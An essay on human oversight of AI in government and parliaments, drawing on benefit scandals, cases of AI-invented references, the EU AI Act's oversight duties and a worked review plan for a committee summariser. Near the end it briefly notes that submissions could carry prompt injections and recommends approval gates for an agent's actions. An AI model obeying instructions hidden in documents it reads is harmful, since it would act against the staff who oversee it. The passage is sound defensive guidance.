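The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for review, and a claimant's foreign nationality could raise the risk score. According to Amnesty International, the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims got no explanation of the score, so they had to check claims without knowing why the model had flagged them. The authority also demanded that parents repay entire years of benefits over small mistakes, and even a perfectly accurate model would not have made that policy fairer.

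The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside. The authority stopped using the model in 2020, the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensating the parents has taken years.

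Overriding individual decisions would have done little in either country, because the worst errors came from rules that applied to everyone. A Robodebt officer who cancelled one debt would have left the calculation in place for the next person. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, staff had the epistemic access to see the problem but not the causal power to stop it. Staff in that position need someone outside the chain of command who can suspend the system.

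### Language models reading case notes

Checking a language model's reading of case notes is a different kind of problem, because even experts may disagree about the right answer. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that suspected it was keeping some families involved for too long. Each family has a plan with agreed activities, such as learning to control anger. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could identify which of the caseworkers' notes recorded progress on the plan.

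A researcher hand-labelled all 6,031 notes from 100 closed cases and discussed the unclear ones with two colleagues from the agency. The model, Llama 3.1, then labelled the same notes. It ran on local computers because the records were sensitive.

| Length of case | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | Irrelevant notes marked as progress | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.604 | 27% | 14% |
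| 146–232 days | 0.550 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 0.402 | 47% | 15% |
| 388 days or more | 0.470 | 38% | 13% |

Kappa is 1 when two sets of labels agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Agreement was lower in the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand.

At these rates, the model would mark as progress about 12 of the 21 notes in an average case from the shortest group, and two or three of those labels would be wrong. In the longest cases, which averaged 124 notes, it would mark about 74 as progress, and a reviewer would have to find the 26 that were wrong. A supervisor who read only the marked notes might believe that a family was making steady progress when its plan was out of date. In many long cases, a new problem, such as a parent's drug use or arrest, had made the plan obsolete.

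Some of the errors are fixable. The model did not recognize local acronyms or identify "Form 1" as a reference to mental health care. It also couldn't identify who had done what, because the researchers had removed the names. Llama 3.1 is a small and fairly old model, and a current one would probably do better.

The disagreement about what counts as progress is harder to remove. One family's plan said the agency would help separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The agency's own experts could see a case for counting this as progress, but also a case against it because mediation was not her job. If a supervisor overrides the model's label here, the log will show a correction even though the label was not clearly wrong.

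Moon and colleagues tested the model on old notes and did not deploy it, so their results can't show whether caseworkers would catch its errors. To measure what share of errors staff catch, the study shows, an agency would first need to agree on the right answers.

### Invented references in official documents

An invented reference should be much easier to catch, because a reviewer can search for the title. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote it under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a judge in Amato, the case that ended Robodebt.

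Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. One reference credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Someone who didn't know the field would have had no reason to suspect the title, but could still have looked it up. Checking all of the report's references, around 140, would have taken less than five hours at two minutes each.

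At least two organisations had a duty to check, since Deloitte was responsible for its work and the department accepted and published it. Each may have relied on the other to do it. After the *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors, Deloitte produced a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, but Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had replaced some single false references with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims had not rested on any particular source.

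In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Reporters at the news site NOTUS checked its references and found seven studies that didn't exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist named as the author of one, said she had not written it. The *Washington Post* then found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web addresses. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the references, but did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Outsiders can't tell which check failed without knowing who compiled the references and who approved them.

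A British case that came to light in January 2026 had more serious consequences. West Midlands Police had advised a safety panel in Birmingham on whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match there, and the panel barred them. The police evidence mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the mistake came from a web search. He then wrote to tell them it had come from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired within days.

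An inspection found signs of confirmation bias in how the force had gathered its evidence. An invented match that supports the expected conclusion is likely to get less scrutiny than one that contradicts it. Researchers have found this pattern, called selective adherence, in experiments. The chief constable's first answer suggests that senior officers did not know the claim came from AI. If so, a rule that officers must check AI output would not have helped much.

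In all three cases, the people who exposed the error worked outside the organisation that made it. That is partly because errors caught internally rarely become news, so these cases can't show how often internal checks succeed. They are also weak evidence about errors in documents that few outsiders read. No outsider like Rudge would read a committee briefing that goes only to members, so an invented study in it could reach a debate unnoticed.

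Governments and parliaments could find out how common the problem is by looking up every reference in a random sample of their reports, including unpublished ones. They should do the same for reports from before 2022, because people also made mistakes in references before they had chatbots. The comparison would give a rate, which can't be calculated from scandals alone.

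## Rules that assign responsibility for human oversight

Deloitte and the Australian department that published its report could each assume that the other had checked the references. A good rule on human oversight prevents this by specifying who must check, what that person may change, when the check happens, and who will notice if it doesn't. The EU's AI Act covers these points more fully than most rules, but its main oversight duties do not apply until December 2027. Parliaments have mostly written their own rules.

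### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, from deployers, which use them. A benefits agency that buys a risk-scoring system is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every AI system, including office chatbots. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee any individual's level. Lawmakers justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies, but it applies to ministries too. A ministry could now probably comply by offering a course on AI errors, even if its reviewers became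 no better at spotting them.

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
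- stop it safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

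These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, particularly access to information and the power to intervene. But neither article limits how many cases one person may review, and deployers may organise their own resources. A manager could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to override a score, then give her 200 files a day. She could argue that she lacked the "necessary support", but the Act doesn't specify how many files are too many.

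The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Allegheny County's screening tool showed some wrong scores for about a year and a half before anyone found the fault. An agency that kept logs for only six months could have reconstructed only about the last third of that period. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one, and a benefits agency would be wise to keep logs for at least as long as people can appeal.

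National market surveillance authorities are responsible for checking compliance, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for EU institutions. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because member states had been slow to set up these authorities.

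### Which public tools count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page applies this to particular tools:

| Tool | High-risk? | Main reason |
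|---|---|---|
| Flags benefit claims for possible fraud, which a case handler then investigates | Yes | A flag can delay or block a benefit |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one applicant | Yes | The answers influence the decision |
| Looks up facts in an applicant's file | Exempt | It evaluates nothing, and the case handler must review the facts |
| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Exempt | The case handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
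| Sends an application to the right office | Outside the list | It does not assess eligibility |

By this reasoning, the French family allowance fund's risk model is probably high-risk, while the tool that searches jobseekers' files is probably exempt as long as it only retrieves facts.

The exemptions for the file search and the medical summariser depend partly on human review, but exempting a tool removes the duties that would make the review effective. Article 26 does not then require anyone to give the case handler training, authority or time, and Article 14 does not require the summariser to be designed so that she stays alert to its errors. If she has 60 reports to get through and reads only the summaries, the reason for the exemption is gone, but the tool may remain exempt. Green similarly complains that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a system without testing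 the review.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, and no authority checks this decision before launch. Providers must still document their reasoning and register the system, so an authority can challenge the decision later. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to make these decisions more consistent.

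Annex III largely leaves out parliamentary work. Its section on justice and democracy covers tools that help judicial authorities, as the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page explains, and systems intended to influence elections or referendums. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* quotes wording about how people vote in elections and referendums, which would not cover a tool that advises members how to vote on a bill. A tool that summarises evidence for a committee is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, although its omissions could affect a law that applies to millions of people. Software that a parliament uses to choose between applicants for a clerk's job could be high-risk, because recruitment is on the list.

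### What applies now

The 2026 amendments changed the dates more than the duties. They left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 as it was.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, in its weaker form | July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

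The last date, August 2030, matters most for existing government systems. A benefits agency that launches a risk score in November 2027 will have more than two and a half years before it must comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. The grace period also covers later copies of the same model, so a city that buys the score in 2029 could wait until August 2030. Agencies therefore have a reason to launch systems early enough to qualify for the grace period and to put off redesigns, including ones that would make the systems easier to oversee.

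The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender's final decision depended heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an agency could follow Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. An agency whose staff almost never depart from a score may already face this problem, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

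### Why a breach of Article 14 would be hard to prove

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain why it was included. The reference was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the European Parliament had cited experiments in which people trusted AI more than their own judgement. The final Act gives no reason for the choice and doesn't mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

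The Act names the error of following a wrong output but not the error of rejecting a correct one, so a provider worried about Article 14 might design a system that encourages reviewers to disagree with its outputs. In the invented example of 1,000 summaries, a reviewer could then spoil more good summaries than she corrects bad ones. In a benefits office, people entitled to help could lose it because an official distrusted a correct result.

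Article 14 also makes only providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, even though deployers control some of its causes, including workload, training and fatigue. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty in Article 26 to provide competent, supported staff should include dealing with automation bias. This reading is sensible, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias and a court may interpret it differently.

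A breach would be difficult to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision is weak evidence because even a good reviewer misses some errors. Re-running a whole review process as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive.

People also sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider treats selection as unfair if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the process fails the provider's test. The employer may still consider it fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's threshold. An overseer who accepted the tool's shortlist might have been biased towards the machine, or might have had good reasons.

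For now, they expect courts to rely on psychologists' opinions of the working conditions, supported by records such as the number of seconds an official spent on each file. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing a particular oversight arrangement could be the best safeguard, but doubt that lawmakers would require such a costly test for every high-risk system.

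A small test could still be informative. Suppose an agency plants ten errors in a reviewer's files. If she normally catches 60% of errors, the chance that she finds two or fewer is about 1%. If she normally catches 30%, the chance is about 38%. Finding only two would be good evidence that her review is weak. The test would not show whether she trusts the system too much or lacks time, but the agency has to fix the problem in either case.

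### National rules for departments

The American, British and Canadian governments have all issued rules or guidance for their own departments, with very different force.

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before using them, train the staff who operate them, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to bring each system into compliance or stop using it. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, so the official who grants the waiver may also be responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

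The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, is guidance that calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. Nobody can approve every reply from a live chatbot, so the Playbook relies more on testing and monitoring in such cases. This is more realistic than requiring a human in the loop everywhere, but the Playbook carries no penalty of its own. It replaced a framework that only 8% of British respondents in Esnaashari and colleagues' survey said they knew.

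Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale and publish the assessment. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The government opened a public register of its AI systems in November 2025.

| | Binding? | Who must arrange oversight | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 | Provider and deployer | National authorities, or the EDPS for EU institutions |
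| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, on federal agencies | The agency | The agency's chief AI officer and the White House budget office |
| UK AI Playbook | No | The department | Mainly the department |
| Canadian directive | Yes, on federal departments | The department | The Treasury Board, with published assessments |

Unlike the other arrangements, a public register lets a journalist or a rejected claimant learn that a system exists and ask who reviews its results. But it can't show whether the review works if it gives neither the system's error rate nor its override rate. Canada's rule on final decisions has a similar limit, since staff in Poland's job centres also had the final say but hardly ever used it.

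### Why parliaments write their own rules

None of these national rules is designed to govern a legislature. Parliaments have a good reason to regulate themselves, because a ministry that could choose their AI tools or inspect the logs might learn which evidence a committee was preparing to use against it. The disadvantage is that the parliamentary administration that buys a tool usually also writes the rules for it and decides whether anyone has broken them.

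The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer includes any "public authority, agency or other body", which is broad enough to cover a parliament. A parliament in the EU therefore probably has a deployer's duty to support its staff's AI literacy. It is less clear who has that duty for members, since they are not staff and don't use AI on the administration's behalf.

International guidance is voluntary. The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) cover strategy, governance, ethics and risk, and emphasise that AI should add to human ability in debate and decision-making without replacing it. The IPU followed them with a planning tool, which Williamson (2025), in *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments*, divides into six levels:

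| Level | AI use | Oversight at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Ad hoc | A few people use chatbots informally | None |
| 1: Initial | Staff learn and experiment | First policy; planning for humans in the loop |
| 2: Emerging | Pilot projects | Ethics policy and systematic risk assessment |
| 3: Implementation | Tools in regular use | Enforcement, public reports and the beginnings of auditing |
| 4: Integration | AI in most major functions | Regular audits and real-time monitoring |
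| 5: Leadership | New technology, including autonomous systems | Rules that anticipate future technology |

A parliament using the framework assesses itself separately on governance, technical capability, organisational capability and democratic impact. Separate assessment is the framework's most useful feature, because a single score could hide the gap between level 4 technical capability and level 2 governance. Williamson stresses that the levels are not a standard every parliament must meet.

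But a parliament could move up the levels without finding out whether its reviewers catch errors. The suggested measures include the number of AI applications in operation, staff literacy scores and the parliament's reputation. "System performance and reliability" could include a tool's error rate, but none of the measures directly covers what reviewers miss. Auditing first appears at level 3, when tools are already in regular use. A committee office could compare 30 summaries with the original submissions during the first pilot, without an advanced auditing team.

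In November 2025, Poland's Sejm adopted binding rules on AI for its staff. The administration can enforce such rules as any employer would, by giving instructions, withdrawing access or disciplining staff who ignore them. These measures don't work on elected members, whose use of AI may also be part of political work that officials should not supervise.

Parliaments have some indirect influence over members. They can require members to accept certain conditions before using an official platform, or refuse to let them spend allowances on tools that fail a security test. They can also set standards for documents regardless of who wrote them. For example, a rule that any law cited in an amendment must exist would apply whether a member, an assistant, a lobbyist or a chatbot drafted it, and a clerk could enforce the rule without asking who used AI. Such a rule would address the European Parliament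 committee chairs' complaint about invented laws more directly than a disclosure rule.

Bahrain's legislature has sought certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To meet the standard, an organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks this, so certification is stronger evidence than a self-assessment on the IPU's scale. But the auditor certifies the management system, not the accuracy of each tool or how carefully each clerk checks for errors. A parliament could have excellent procedures for recording errors but record very few because its staff don't notice them.

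### An arrangement for the committee's summariser

Suppose the committee clerk's parliament decides to use the summariser for the 400 submissions on the housing bill. It could adopt the following arrangement:

| Part | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of the committee office, who can suspend the tool and must find the staff time |
| Review | The clerk reads 20 random submissions before seeing any summaries, then checks each summary against the linked passages; she can correct it or hold it back |
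| Sampling | A colleague from another committee reads 30 random submissions in full and compares them with the approved summaries |
| Error log | For each error: the submission, the type, who found it, whether it had reached members and what happened next; the office keeps both the AI's version and the corrected one |
| Stop rule | Two seriously wrong summaries in the sample, any leak of confidential evidence, or a change of model without a new test |
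| Review date | After three months, when permission to use the tool lapses unless the owner renews it in writing |

A summary is seriously wrong if it invents a claim, reverses a witness's position or leaves out a main demand. The office has to agree on this definition before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to call an awkward omission minor.

The owner needs to budget staff hours for this arrangement. If reading a submission takes 15 minutes and checking a summary takes two, the clerk needs five hours for her 20 submissions and more than 13 for the 400 summaries, but she has only 15 working hours before the hearing. Her colleague needs another seven and a half hours for the sample. The total is about 26 hours, compared with 100 for reading everything. The summariser saves this time only if the owner assigns a second person to the review, in addition to the colleague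 who does the sampling, or gives them longer.

The stop rule will not catch every bad set of summaries. With a random sample of 30 from 400, the chance of finding at least two seriously wrong summaries depends on how many there are:

| Seriously wrong summaries among the 400 | Chance that the stop rule applies |
|---|---|
| 8 (2%) | 11% |
| 20 (5%) | 45% |
| 40 (10%) | 83% |
| 80 (20%) | 99% |

The sample will nearly always expose a terrible tool but will miss a 5% error rate more often than not. If the committee can't accept 20 bad summaries, it needs either a larger sample or combined results from several bills before deciding whether to keep the tool.

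The office must also know what it will do if it stops. Reading all the submissions in two days would take seven people, so the owner might agree with the chair in advance that staff will read the invited witnesses' submissions in full and report on the rest after the hearing. Without such a plan, the owner will be under great pressure to ignore the rule the afternoon before a hearing.

Sampling may still miss omissions, especially if the colleague doesn't know much about housing. Witnesses are best able to spot when their own arguments are missing, so the committee could send each of them the summary of their submission and invite corrections, or publish the summaries beside the originals if its rules on evidence allow. Some witnesses would lobby for more space, so the clerk should correct factual errors and omissions without letting witnesses rewrite the text. The replies would also let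 the office log errors without relying on its own staff to find them.

The log should also record how long the clerk had to check each summary. Then nobody can blame her alone if she had only 90 seconds and missed an invented figure that later reached a debate.

### If the summariser becomes an agent

The supplier might then offer an AI agent that would read submissions as they arrived, summarise them, choose possible witnesses, write to them and put the papers on the committee's website. Sampling alone would no longer be enough. A colleague who finds a bad summary before the hearing can have it corrected, but she can't unsend an invitation or take back a confidential submission that people have already downloaded.

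Errors can also build up over several steps. If the agent takes 20 steps for each submission and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all 20 correctly only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are unrelated. The sample would therefore have to include the full record of what the agent read, decided and sent for each submission, as well as the finished summary.

Requiring approval of everything would fail for a different reason. Five approvals for each of 400 submissions would make 2,000, or one every 27 seconds over the clerk's two days. She could do little but click. The owner should instead limit what the agent can do:

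| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read submissions and draft summaries | Allowed, with sampling |
| Suggest witnesses | Allowed, but staff choose from the full list |
| Write to a witness or publish a document | Only after a named person approves it |
| Delete evidence or open confidential drafts | Blocked by the software |

If the committee invites 12 witnesses, the clerk approves 12 letters and can read each one properly. Choosing the witnesses needs particular care, even though a suggestion is easy to reverse. If the agent consistently overlooks small tenants' groups, the hearing may be one-sided even if every letter is correct. Staff should compare its suggestions with a list they made beforehand.

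Submissions could also contain prompt injections. Making the agent unable to send or publish anything without approval is stronger protection than telling it to ignore hidden instructions.

The stop rule has to change as well. Staff can stop a summariser by ignoring its output, but to stop an agent, someone must be able to cancel its access immediately, including outside office hours, and find out which actions it had already completed. If it has invited six of 12 witnesses, for example, staff need to know which ones. Article 14's requirement that a system can halt "in a safe state" is useful here even for a tool that is not high-risk.

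The AI Act classifies systems largely by their purpose, so acting on its own does not by itself make an agent high-risk. The IPU's framework places autonomous systems at level 5 and calls for "robust oversight mechanisms" without defining them. Parliaments can buy agents well before reaching level 5, so they will have to decide for themselves what those agents are allowed to do.

### Have any rules changed practice?

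Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply, so there is no evidence on them. The little evidence on the softer rules is discouraging. Suvanto and colleagues found no sign that anyone had followed the IPU's advice to label AI use. The European Parliament has a labelling rule for its staff, but that doesn't show that they follow it.

Older laws and rules have had clearer effects. Parliamentary privilege delayed Copilot at Westminster, data protection rules kept the Bundestag's chatbot on its own server, and court cases helped to end Australia's Robodebt and Poland's profiling. In each case, somebody with the power to stop a system had a specific legal reason to use that power.

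These rules changed which systems institutions used and where they ran, but that doesn't show that reviewers became better at finding errors. One Polish rule that did concern reviewers required them to give written reasons whenever they changed a profile, which may have made them less willing to change one. A fairer rule would sometimes also require staff to justify leaving a profile unchanged.

A parliament could test a rule on oversight before making it permanent. If 20 committees used the same summariser, it could choose ten at random to adopt the arrangement above and leave the others with their existing guidance. It could then plant the same ten errors in each committee's practice material, using material from a finished inquiry so that no false summary reached a member. The parliament could see whether the rule had improved the review by comparing how many errors each group caught and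 how many correct summaries each group introduced errors into. The clerks would know it was a test, so both groups might be more careful than usual, but the difference between them would still be better evidence than a signed policy or a training attendance record.
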